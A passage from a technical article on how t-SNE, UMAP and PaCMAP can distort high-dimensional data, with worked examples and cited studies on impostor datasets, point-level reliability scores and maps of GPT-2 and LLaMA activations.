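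Theorem 5 shows the reverse, that almost identical datasets can give completely different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each map, whose corresponding distances differ by as little as one likes. The proof uses a regular simplex, a set of equally spaced points such as the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Every map that t-SNE can produce can also come from a tiny distortion of a simplex. In an experiment with 200 points, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances by no more than about 1% and got strikingly different maps.

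The perplexity setting plays a large part in making clusters look sharper than they are. When all distances are nearly equal, t-SNE shrinks the bandwidths until the small remaining differences produce the chosen perplexity. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) analyses the method with fixed bandwidths instead. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best possible map then squeezes almost all the points into a tiny disc. For more than three exactly equidistant points, it puts them all in the same place. Plotting programs usually enlarge a map to fill the page, so a reader may miss such a collapse without checking the axes.

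Theorem 9 limits how far t-SNE can place an outlier from the other points. It bounds a ratio: the width of the widest straight strip that fits between one point and all the others, divided by the largest distance among the others, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. In a large stationary map, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. Bergam and colleagues round the limit up to 4 in their conference slides.

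The limit exists because even an outlier's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, so its pairs always have at least 1/(2n) of the total p, where n is the number of points. As the outlier moves away in the map, its share of q falls until it is smaller than its share of p, and attraction pulls the outlier back.

### Distance concentration

Ordinary data can resemble a simplex, in which all points are the same distance apart, without being constructed to. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The variation therefore shrinks relative to the total, an effect called distance concentration. For two random points from a round Gaussian cloud in D dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/D) times its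 average. That is 82% in three dimensions, 5% in 768 and 2% in 4,096.

Hidden states are less extreme because their numbers are not independent. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) measured distances between hidden states in five language models (OPT, Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the last layer's hidden state at the final token of 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections. In every model, the shortest distances were well separated from zero. For Pythia on a collection of books, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. But the distances varied more than those between random Gaussian points.

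A map of wide hidden states may therefore turn a small difference in distance into a wide gap, and small changes in the distances may rearrange the map. The size of the risk depends on how many directions the hidden states actually vary in, which may be far fewer than their 768 or 4,096 dimensions.

### When the cancellation is useful

Independent noise in every dimension adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels most of that amount. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and credit John Lee and Michel Verleysen, who studied it in 2011. In one test, Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became nearly equal as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE map still showed the two clusters clearly.

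Squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same map whether the 100 they share is noise or real variation. If it is noise, the map has correctly recovered a pattern based on 1 and 4. If it is real variation, because every text in a group differs from the others in its own way, the map has hidden most of the differences between the hidden states. Instruments measure gene activity imperfectly, so noise is a natural explanation in that data. A network computes its hidden states almost exactly, so the "noise" there is usually real variation that the researcher considers irrelevant.

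The noise also doesn't cancel exactly. If it adds 100 on average to the squared distances in 768 dimensions, the amount varies by about 5 from pair to pair. That is more than the difference between 101 and 104, so individual neighbours become unreliable. Clusters can still appear because each point has many neighbours and the errors partly average out.

### Proofs that real clusters appear

Earlier theorems are more favourable to t-SNE. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that early exaggeration, the opening stage with extra attraction, can recover well-separated clusters. They showed that the points in each cluster draw together, but did not rule out different clusters merging.

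In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) call a cluster fully visible if its points are at least twice as close to each other in the map as to any point outside it. They prove that, with high probability, t-SNE makes every cluster fully visible if the distances within each cluster are all similar, the distances between clusters are somewhat larger, and no cluster is too small.

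For round Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in each of D dimensions, the guarantee requires the centres to be only about D^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 8, while each cluster has a radius of about 64. Two points in the same cluster are then about 90.5 apart, compared with about 90.9 for two points in different clusters. The omitted factors make the real requirement stricter, but clusters can meet it and still overlap heavily. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the impostor, because in both cases t-SNE shows a clear gap where the distances differ only slightly.

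The proofs use somewhat unusual settings. As Li and Mossel point out, they assume an attraction multiplier that grows with the number of points, while programs normally use 12, and they cover t-SNE only up to the end of early exaggeration. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the map changed considerably after that stage. The theorems also show only that separated clusters in the data lead to separated clusters in the map. A clustered map can also come from data that is not strongly clustered.

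Clusters that don't meet the conditions may not appear. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show properly, even after reasonable adjustments to its settings.

### One central point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The PCA plot barely changed. The added point also made the clusters disappear from t-SNE maps of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

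The centre of a simplex is 0.71 times as far from each corner as the corners are from each other, so in nearly equidistant data, a point at the centre is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. By a rough calculation with t-SNE's original formula and a perplexity of 30, each of the 400 points would assign about half its total probability to the added point. This pulls both clusters towards the added point and weakens the links within each cluster.

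In Theorem 7, Bergam and colleagues consider the extreme case of a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts. They constructed one dataset with no clusters and another with a silhouette score of 0.42. After they added a central point to each, t-SNE's loss was identical for both.

They also tested real text, using the language model RoBERTa to embed each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics as a vector of 1,024 numbers. They added two kinds of points, each in a separate test, and calculated the map's silhouette score from the original articles alone.

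| Points added | Where they lay | Effect on the t-SNE map |
|---|---|---|
| 220 (about 10%) | Near the centre, between topics | Silhouette score roughly halved |
| 1,100 (about 50%) | Far outside the data | Topic clusters remained intact |

The outliers did less damage than the central points, although there were five times as many of them, because few articles have an outlier among their nearest neighbours. Bergam and colleagues made the central points by averaging the centre of a large cluster with ten random articles, to connect articles that belong apart. A random sample of articles would rarely contain so many points like these.

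Similar points can occur naturally, though. Nielsen and colleagues defined a hub as a point that is among the 10 nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. They found hubs among the hidden states of all five models, often near texts with unrelated meanings. They studied neighbour lists rather than maps, so it is unclear how much these hubs distort a t-SNE map. A researcher can also create central points by accident, for example by mixing individual hidden states with averages over many texts. Averaging moves a vector towards the centre. Researchers can find such points before making the map by counting how often each point appears in the others' neighbour lists.

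### Hidden outliers

Theorem 9 allows a ratio of up to 3.27, but t-SNE rarely showed an outlier with a ratio above 0.2 in Bergam and colleagues' experiments. One test used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, with each transaction described by 30 numbers. Every fraudulent transaction was an outlier in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in. PCA worked well here because the frauds differed along directions with a lot of variation, which is not true of all outliers.

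Groups of similar outliers are easier to see than single outliers because they are each other's neighbours, but whether they show up depends on the method. In *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024), unusual X-ray images formed small satellite clusters in the UMAP map that were largely absent from the TriMap and PaCMAP maps. For a single unusual hidden state, the distance to its nearest neighbour in the original space is a better guide than any of these maps.

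### UMAP has almost the same weakness

UMAP gives the link from point i to point j the weight exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ), where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. If we add a constant to every distance (not to its square), ρᵢ grows by the same amount, so dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ doesn't change and UMAP builds the same graph.

The next table returns to the handwritten 4 whose three neighbours were at distances 1, 2 and 3, with the same settings as before.

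| Change | New distances | Farthest ÷ nearest | t-SNE probabilities | UMAP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.727, 0.236, 0.036 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |
| 100 added to squared distances | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 | 1.04 | 0.727, 0.236, 0.036 | 1, 0.458, 0.127 |
| 10 added to distances | 11, 12, 13 | 1.18 | 0.746, 0.204, 0.050 | 1, 0.414, 0.171 |

Each method cancels one kind of constant exactly and the other approximately. Consistent with this, when Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cell data and its impostor, the two maps looked much alike, though the clusters were in different positions. UMAP was also very unstable on the slightly distorted simplexes.

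In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, adding a single central point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, although adding several could still change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably. This may be because UMAP limits the weight of any link to 1. With 15 neighbours, the weights from each point add up to 3.9, so the nearest neighbour accounts for about a quarter of the total, compared with about half in the t-SNE calculation above.

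UMAP tended to put faraway outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE usually left them at the edges. On the BBC articles, UMAP's placement could make the topic clusters less clear.

The evidence for UMAP comes from these experiments and from its formula. Verma notes that UMAP has no theoretical results comparable to those on t-SNE.

### What this means for PaCMAP

PaCMAP uses distances mainly to choose pairs. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change their order, so it doesn't affect which mid-near pairs PaCMAP chooses. It doesn't affect the further pairs either, because PaCMAP draws them at random.

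According to Wang and colleagues, PaCMAP chooses near pairs in two steps. At the default settings, it lists each point's 60 nearest neighbours, then divides each squared distance by σᵢσⱼ and keeps the 10 neighbours with the smallest results. Here σ is a point's average distance to its fourth, fifth and sixth neighbours. The list of 60 is the same for an impostor, but the final 10 may differ slightly because the values of σ become nearly equal and no longer correct for differences in density.

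PaCMAP's loss does not use the original distances once the pairs have been chosen. A neighbour only 1% closer than the other points attracts as strongly as one ten times closer. PaCMAP should therefore draw an impostor much like the original, and the width of its gaps is not a reliable measure of separation either.

This conclusion comes from the formulas. Bergam and colleagues tested only t-SNE and UMAP, and there seems to be no published test of PaCMAP on impostors. Such a test would have to turn off PaCMAP's initial reduction to 100 dimensions, which could remove most of the added constant before PaCMAP chooses any pairs.

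A related experiment in *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model in the High-dimensional Data Space* (2025) used five round Gaussian clusters in four dimensions. t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP all showed five clusters, but separated them by different amounts. The PaCMAP layout represented each cluster as flat, although the real clusters filled all four dimensions. The experiment did not test nearly equal distances, but it is another reason not to take the gaps or shapes in a PaCMAP map literally.

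### Limits for every flat map

Some losses are unavoidable with any method. Li and Mossel give an argument based on crowding. Suppose we place 10,000 points in a square one unit wide and divide it into 400 equal square boxes. At most 400 points can be alone in a box, so at least 96% share a box with another point and are within 0.071 units of it. If the points come from a high-dimensional sphere with a radius of 1, almost certainly no two were within 0.2 units in the original data.

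This argument applies to every map that fits on a page. On such a sphere, even a point's true nearest neighbour is far away, but a map that placed the two together would still preserve a real neighbour. The argument therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the points have a false neighbour.

Snoeck and colleagues consider maps in which all neighbours are closer together than some distance r, and all other pairs are at least a chosen multiple of r apart. For most neighbour networks, the number of dimensions such a map needs grows with the logarithm of the number of points, as the first section explained.

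Clear clusters do not generally remove this limit. Snoeck and colleagues studied random networks in which links are more common within groups than between them, and the required number of dimensions typically still grew with the logarithm of the number of points. The limit becomes much weaker if nearly all members of a group are neighbours of one another and the map is allowed to place some non-neighbours closer than r. A network with 10 neighbours per point and 1,000 points per cluster does not meet the first condition, because each point neighbours at most about 1% of its cluster.

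The formulas are less decisive for datasets of ordinary size. For 10,000 points with 10 neighbours each, and a multiple of 1, the lower bound is only about 1.5 dimensions, so it does not rule out a perfect two-dimensional map. A separate bound for ordinary Euclidean space is more than 600 dimensions for 10,000 points, but it applies to most possible networks, in which a typical point is linked to about half of the others. k-NN recall is therefore more informative than either bound about lost neighbours in a particular table of hidden states.

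Snoeck and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict the proof by Arora and colleagues, which concerns whole clusters rather than the neighbours within them. For example, Li and Mossel took 1,000 random points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE separated the caps correctly, but when they coloured the points by another coordinate, the colours were mixed throughout both clusters.

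## Testing single points in maps of image-classifier features

A map can have a good average score and still misplace some points. Suppose a map of an image classifier's activations shows one photograph deep inside a cluster of horses. Checking whether it belongs there requires a test for that single point. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) developed two such tests in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* and tried them on an image classifier's features. In computer vision, "features" usually means the activations just before the network picks a class, not the learned directions in Anthropic's study.

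### Turning a finished map into a function

Unlike PCA, ordinary t-SNE doesn't produce a formula for placing new inputs on the map. To see where a slightly different photograph would land, one would have to run t-SNE again, which could move all the other points too.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with the leave-one-out principle from statistics, which assumes that one point more or less hardly changes the overall result. They hold the finished map fixed, add one new input x, and look for the position y where the loss is lowest. For t-SNE, the part of the loss that depends on y is

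−2 Σ pᵢ log wᵢ + log(Z + 2 Σ wᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the averaged neighbour probability between x and input i, wᵢ is the similarity 1 / (1 + r²) between y and point i in the map, and Z is the sum of w over all existing pairs, counting each pair twice. The first term pulls y towards the neighbours of x, and the second pushes it away from every point. Only the two coordinates of y are unknown. Repeating the search for every possible x gives a function from the input space to the plane, called the LOO-map.

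Liu and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing maps before and after deleting one point. The table shows the total change in positions as a fraction of the map's size, averaged over 20 trials.

| Dataset | 1,000 points | 3,000 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clusters | 0.068 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 0.074 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 image features | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
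| Gene activity in cells | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.044 |

The changes are small, and for every dataset except the image features they clearly shrink as the dataset grows.

*Visualizing stability* (Zabel, Hennig and Nieselt, 2026) provides some independent support. They calculated how every position in a t-SNE map responds to small changes in each input, without holding any points fixed. In a map of 48 averaged samples of immune cells, each sample's position depended almost entirely on its own data.

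But the assumption fails if one point has a dominant influence, like the central point that hid two clusters in Bergam and colleagues' test. Deleting a typical point would not reveal this problem, so it is worth checking for hubs before relying on the LOO-map.

### A jump between two clusters

Liu and colleagues drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters in a plane. The data were already two-dimensional, so a perfect map would copy them. t-SNE, at a perplexity of 50, separated the clusters.

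They then moved an extra input in a straight line from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other, and calculated its lowest-loss position in the map along the way. Near the midpoint, the loss had two minima, one at each cluster. Between 47% and 48% of the way, the lower minimum switched from one cluster to the other, so the input's position jumped across the gap.

A simplified calculation shows why. Replace each cluster with a single point, put the two points 10 units apart on the page, and ignore repulsion. Let s be the share of the new input's neighbour probability that goes to the left cluster. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

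s log(1 + r₁²) + (1 − s) log(1 + r₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the left and right clusters in the map.

| Share s of the left cluster | Loss beside the left cluster | Loss halfway | Loss beside the right cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2.35 | 3.26 | 2.26 |
| 0.50 | 2.30 | 3.26 | 2.30 |
| 0.51 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 2.35 |

When the share rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the best position moves 9.8 units, from the right valley to the left one. Halfway between the clusters is never a good place for an input that belongs equally to both, because t-SNE's attraction weakens with distance. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, as it does for a spring, the best position would be a weighted average and would move by only 0.2 units.

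t-SNE pushes points from the overlap between two clusters to the edge of one or the other, so the reader sees two distinct groups with no doubtful cases between them. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity.

### Small groups that are not in the data

At a perplexity of 5, the same 500 points broke into many small groups. The loss for an added input now had many shallow, irregularly placed valleys. As the input moved steadily from one centre to the other, its position in the map stayed in one valley and then jumped to another, which is a fracture-inducing discontinuity. Points that get stuck in these valleys form small groups with no counterpart in the data.

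A larger perplexity usually reduces the problem, probably because it links each point to more neighbours. Current t-SNE programs link each point to about 15 others at a perplexity of 5 and about 150 at a perplexity of 50. With only 15 links, a few neighbours can each create a separate valley, while the pulls of 150 neighbours largely blend together.

### The two scores

The perturbation score detects overconfidence-inducing discontinuities. It is the largest distance a point moves on the map when its input is shifted by a moderate amount and its best position is recomputed with all other points held fixed. The shifts go forwards and backwards along the leading principal components of the data. A point near a discontinuity gets a high score because one of the shifts carries it into another cluster.

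Computing the perturbation score requires a separate optimisation for every point and direction. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* compared the score with two interactive tools on 1,500 points. Even with a faster approximation, the score took about ten times as long as either tool.

The singularity score detects fracture-inducing discontinuities. It measures how sensitive a point's position is to an extremely small change in its input. If the input changes by ε, the position moves by about

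−H⁻¹Bε

where H is a 2 × 2 matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the point's position, and B describes how the force on the point changes with its input. The score is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the flattest direction. On a nearly flat surface, a tiny force can move the point a long way, so the score is high. This score is cheaper because it needs no new optimisation.

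The simplified example shows why one score cannot replace the other. With s at 0.50, the point is in a steep valley beside one cluster. The smallest curvature there is 0.96 and the singularity score is only 1.04. This low score does not indicate that a slight change in the input could move the point 9.8 units. The perturbation score can detect the jump because it uses larger steps. If the clusters were only 2 units apart, the surface halfway between them would be flat in one direction and the singularity score there would be infinite.

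### Ambiguous photographs and textures

For the main case, Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to map features of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The features were the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes for each image before choosing a class.

Liu and colleagues measured each image's ambiguity by the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which is 0 bits if the network is certain and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two classes. Some images with high entropy sat in the map's well-separated clusters, which made nearly every image seem to belong clearly to one class. These high-entropy images did look ambiguous. Many of them also had high perturbation scores, even though the calculation uses neither labels nor class probabilities.

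A researcher who has the class probabilities can use them to look for ambiguous images directly. The score is more useful for activations with no classifier attached, such as those from a middle layer, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 doesn't show how well it works on those activations.

A second experiment added photographs of textured surfaces, such as striped or dotted ones, from the Describable Textures Dataset. These photographs belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, yet t-SNE placed some of them inside the CIFAR-10 clusters, where a reader of the map would mistake them for members of those classes.

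The perturbation score separated the textures from the CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.75. A randomly chosen texture therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful but too weak to filter out textures reliably. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the CIFAR-10 images would catch only about 37% of the textures.

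Liu and colleagues report that their scores did better than existing methods at detecting such distortions and at choosing settings. But distances to the nearest neighbours in the original features are still a simpler first measure for finding unfamiliar inputs.

### Choosing the perplexity

The singularity scores also help to choose t-SNE's perplexity. One makes maps at several perplexities and plots the highest scores from each against perplexity. The curve falls steeply as perplexity increases, then levels off. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity no smaller than the elbow, where the steep fall ends. They illustrated the effect on the image features and tested the rule on single-cell data.

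The elbow sets only a lower limit. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows what can go wrong above it in t-SNE maps of 2,000 cells from hydra, a small freshwater animal. At a perplexity of 80, the map exaggerated the gaps between the main cell types. At 500, those cell types blended more gradually, but some neighbours near the edge of the map ended up on opposite sides of it. A perplexity of 500 is a quarter of the number of cells, so rare cell types have far too few members to fill their neighbour lists.

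### UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP

Liu and colleagues also found both kinds of discontinuity in maps from UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP. The loss formulas partly explain this. With a = b = 1, UMAP's attraction comes from the same log(1 + r²) loss as in the two-cluster calculation. In PaCMAP, the pull between near pairs weakens beyond about 1.9 units, so by the same calculation, the loss for an input that belongs equally to two clusters has two local minima once the clusters are more than about 3.8 units apart.

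Liu and colleagues derived the singularity score for UMAP, but the R package covers only t-SNE, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms' *mapcontinuity-ne-reliability*. Anyone who wants the scores for UMAP, TriMap or PaCMAP would have to write the code.

Once PaCMAP has chosen its pairs, its loss no longer depends on the original distances, so a very small change in an input usually has no effect unless it changes which points are paired. One could still compute the curvature of the loss, but it would not measure sensitivity to small changes in the data. The perturbation score should work better, as long as the program chooses new pairs after each step.

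For UMAP, an alternative is to add noise to the whole dataset and remake the map. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) does this at several noise levels and tracks how well each point keeps its original neighbours. Among the most sensitive points, UMAP's results varied more than those of the other methods tested, and a bridge between two parts of its map broke up. Changing all the points at once can reveal shifts that the LOO-map rules out by assumption.

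### What the scores can miss

Both scores are calculated by moving one point while the rest of the map stays fixed, so they cannot detect a whole cluster in the wrong place. If t-SNE draws the cluster of horses beside the trucks instead of beside the deer, every horse may still have a low score because its position among the other horses is stable.

The singularity score also cannot distinguish strongly separated clusters from the previous section's impostors, because it depends only on the neighbour probabilities and the map. The perturbation score can differ between the two datasets, because a step of fixed length may be small relative to the gap in one and large relative to the gap in the other. Its results therefore depend on the step length. A short step can miss a jump, and a long one can flag points far from any boundary.

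A point's sensitivity has to be scored, because its place within a cluster is not a reliable guide. When Zabel and colleagues mapped 1,000 immune cells, the most sensitive positions were at the border between two similar types of T cell, as expected. But cells in the dense cores of some well-separated clusters were often more sensitive than those at the edges. Their method lets all the points move together, which is more realistic than holding the map fixed, but computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of points and becomes demanding above about 10,000. Like the singularity score, the method considers only very small changes, so it can miss a jump a short distance away.

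All these calculations also use a single finished map. A different random start can produce a map in which different points are unstable, so Zabel and colleagues suggest comparing several runs before examining one closely.

A high score marks a point as doubtful but doesn't identify its true neighbours. In the test on 1,500 points from a Swiss roll with uneven density, t-SNE tore the sheet, and high perturbation scores marked the tear but didn't show which points had been next to each other before it. As noise in the data increased, high and low scores became more mixed and the tear was harder to make out. To find a flagged photograph's true neighbours, the next step is to list the nearest ones in the original 512 numbers and look at those images.

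## Attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues used PCA and UMAP to map the outputs of the attention and MLP components in GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. In both models, both methods placed the attention outputs in one region and the MLP outputs in another. Ning and colleagues know of no earlier report of this separation. Both components add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a real separation would mean that they add vectors pointing in different directions.

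### From text to map

This finding uses only two of the six places in each block where Ning and colleagues recorded activations: the outputs of attention and the MLP before the model adds them to the residual stream. After the addition, an output may be only a small part of the vector. If the residual stream vector has length 100 and a component adds an output of length 5 at right angles to it, the cosine between the vectors before and after is 0.999. A map of the residual stream would put the two vectors in almost the same place, and the difference between attention and the MLP would be hard to see.

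The text came from PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919. The table lists the main choices for each model.

| Step | GPT-2 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 128 passages of 1,024 tokens | 64 passages of 2,048 tokens |
| First token | Ordinary text | A special token that marks the beginning |
| Blocks in the map | 2–8, out of 0–11 | 6–27, out of 0–31 |
| Reduction before mapping | None | PCA from 4,096 to 512 dimensions |
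| Points in the PCA map | Averages over passages | Averages over passages |
| Points in the UMAP map | Individual states | Individual states |

It is unclear which GPT-2 model Ning and colleagues used. They name GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 blocks, but they number the blocks from 0 to 11. Their blog post version has the same mismatch. Twelve blocks fit the smallest GPT-2, which *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) describes as having 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The smallest model seems more likely, since the block numbers also determined which states went into the maps. If they did use GPT-2 Large, blocks 2 to 8 are early blocks, not middle ones.

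The reduction to 512 dimensions keeps an eighth of LLaMA's directions. Ning and colleagues say this has little effect on the results. That may be true of the maps, but the model uses many of the discarded directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) deleted a component's output in the newer Llama-3.1-8B and restored it one principal direction at a time. To recover 99% of the lost prediction performance, they needed 39% of the directions for attention outputs and 95% for MLP outputs. The LLaMA maps therefore probably leave out more of the MLPs' contribution than of attention's. GPT-2's outputs kept all their dimensions and showed the same separation, so the reduction cannot have caused it there.

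Averaging has a larger effect, because it can make two groups that overlap heavily look completely separate. Ning and colleagues fitted the axes of their PCA maps to individual states but plotted averages over passages. The average of 64 independent values has one-eighth the standard deviation of a single value. Suppose attention and MLP outputs differ by 1 unit on average in some direction, and the individual states in each group have a standard deviation of 1. A line halfway between the groups would leave 31% of the individual states on the wrong side, but only 0.003% of the averages of 64.

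### Very long first tokens

In both models, the hidden state at the first position has a much larger norm than the others. To test whether the special beginning token causes this, Ning and colleagues gave LLaMA every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the first token. The vast majority produced a state with a large norm, so the position matters more than the token. The norm at the first position becomes large after a few blocks and shrinks again in the last ones. At later positions, the norm grows gradually from block to block but never becomes as large.

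Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a few individual activations, some of them 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the starting token and at the first period or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text, so they carry almost no information about a particular passage, but the model uses them as a constant bias. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they originate in one layer, where the MLP amplifies the first token's state to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the other tokens' states.

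One such state can dominate a PCA map. For example, a dataset might contain 100 ordinary states in four groups of 25, at (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), and one long state at (0, 0, 200). PCA without centring, as in Ning and colleagues' maps, uses the directions with the largest sums of squares.

| Preparation | Sums of squares in the three dimensions | Dimensions PCA shows | What the map shows |
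|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 100, 40,000 | Third and first | Two groups and one distant point |
| Long state removed | 400, 100, 0 | First and second | Four groups |
| All states scaled to length 1 | 80, 20, 1 | First and second | Four groups, with the long state in the middle |

Without preparation, PCA uses an entire axis for the long state, and the four groups collapse into two. These are 4 units apart on a page 200 units wide, so a reader might see only one group. Subtracting the average first would not help, because it reduces the third sum only to 39,604.

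Scaling to unit length makes the four groups visible again, but it also hides the unusually long state among the others. Ning and colleagues left out the first tokens and drew the PCA maps with and without scaling to unit length. Attention and MLP outputs separated in both versions, and also in the UMAP maps, which used cosine distance, so a difference in length cannot fully explain the separation.

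Leaving out the first position doesn't always remove every long state. According to *House of Cards* (2024), the huge values in Mistral-7B sit at the first delimiter, such as a period. They move to the beginning token if the text starts with one, and appear at both tokens if the beginning token comes after the delimiter. Ning and colleagues found another exception when they gave LLaMA a long run of the letter "e". The states stayed short for about 100 tokens, then gradually grew almost as long as the first one and pointed in a similar direction. Sorting the states by length and inspecting the longest is therefore safer than deleting position 0 and assuming the rest are ordinary.

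### Shared directions and dominant dimensions

Hidden states often point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. It is usually measured as the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√d (derived in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, 2026), or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in selected layers of 21 models, including the Qwen3 family and SmolLM3.

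*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. A value near 1 means one shared direction dominates. If every vector has length 1, the average cosine is nearly the square of this ratio, so the two measures give the same information.

A map can separate states even when their cosine similarity is 0.99. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the shared one. The cosine distance between two states is then 1/101 of the cosine distance between their own vectors. UMAP adjusts its bandwidths to the scale of the distances, so it would build the same graph with or without the shared vector. Adding the same vector to every state does not change Euclidean distances. It does affect PCA without centring,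 because the first axis then follows the shared vector, which contains no information about how the states differ.

Holmström and colleagues found something similar in real states, which are less tidy. They scored how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine included tokens from other languages, before and after subtracting the average state. Across the 21 models, the score changed by only 0.003 on average.

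A separate problem is that variance can be spread unevenly across dimensions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes that average cosine does not measure this, and also reports IsoScore, which is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all dimensions and lower if a few dimensions have most of it. Subtracting the average does not change IsoScore.

In the extreme case, a single dimension determines most of the similarity between states. Timkey and van Schijndel examined four older language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. By these figures, that dimension accounts for about 99% of a typical vector's squared length.

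They then calculated the cosines between 500,000 random pairs of tokens, with and without the dominant dimensions. The table shows how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained.

| Model and layer | One dimension removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input embeddings | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| GPT-2, final layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
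| XLNet, final layer | 3% | 2% |

In the later layers, removing one to three dimensions replaced most of the pairs that looked similar with different ones. Euclidean distance gave similar results. When Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero, they found that the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. A map based on raw distances can therefore mainly show dimensions the model hardly uses. The dominant dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

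Scaling vectors to unit length does not help here, because a dimension that dominates a vector still dominates it after scaling. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation. After this, cosine similarity matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. Another remedy is to subtract the average and delete the top few principal components. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this method to Mu and Viswanath's 2018 work on word vectors.

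Both remedies can also change the pattern under study. Standardisation gives a nearly constant dimension as much influence as any other, and if attention and MLP outputs differ mainly along the first principal component, removing that component removes most of the difference. Ning and colleagues report neither remedy, so it is unknown whether the separation depends on a few dimensions. Comparing maps with and without standardisation would be an easy way to check.

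### Repeated UMAP runs and their outliers

In an appendix, Ning and colleagues responded to a reviewer who questioned the stability of their UMAP maps. They had fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen states and used the result to place 500,000 others. In repeated runs, attention and MLP outputs always separated. The GPT-2 maps looked much the same each time, but some LLaMA maps contained a few points so far away that everything else was squeezed into a small area. Of the six LLaMA maps they show, three had no such outliers, two were moderately squeezed and one was severely squeezed.

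UMAP places a new state according to its nearest neighbours among the fitted states. If new attention outputs land among the fitted attention outputs, most of their neighbours in the 512-dimensional space are probably attention outputs too. But the new states came from the same passages as the fitted ones, so this does not test whether the pattern holds for other texts.

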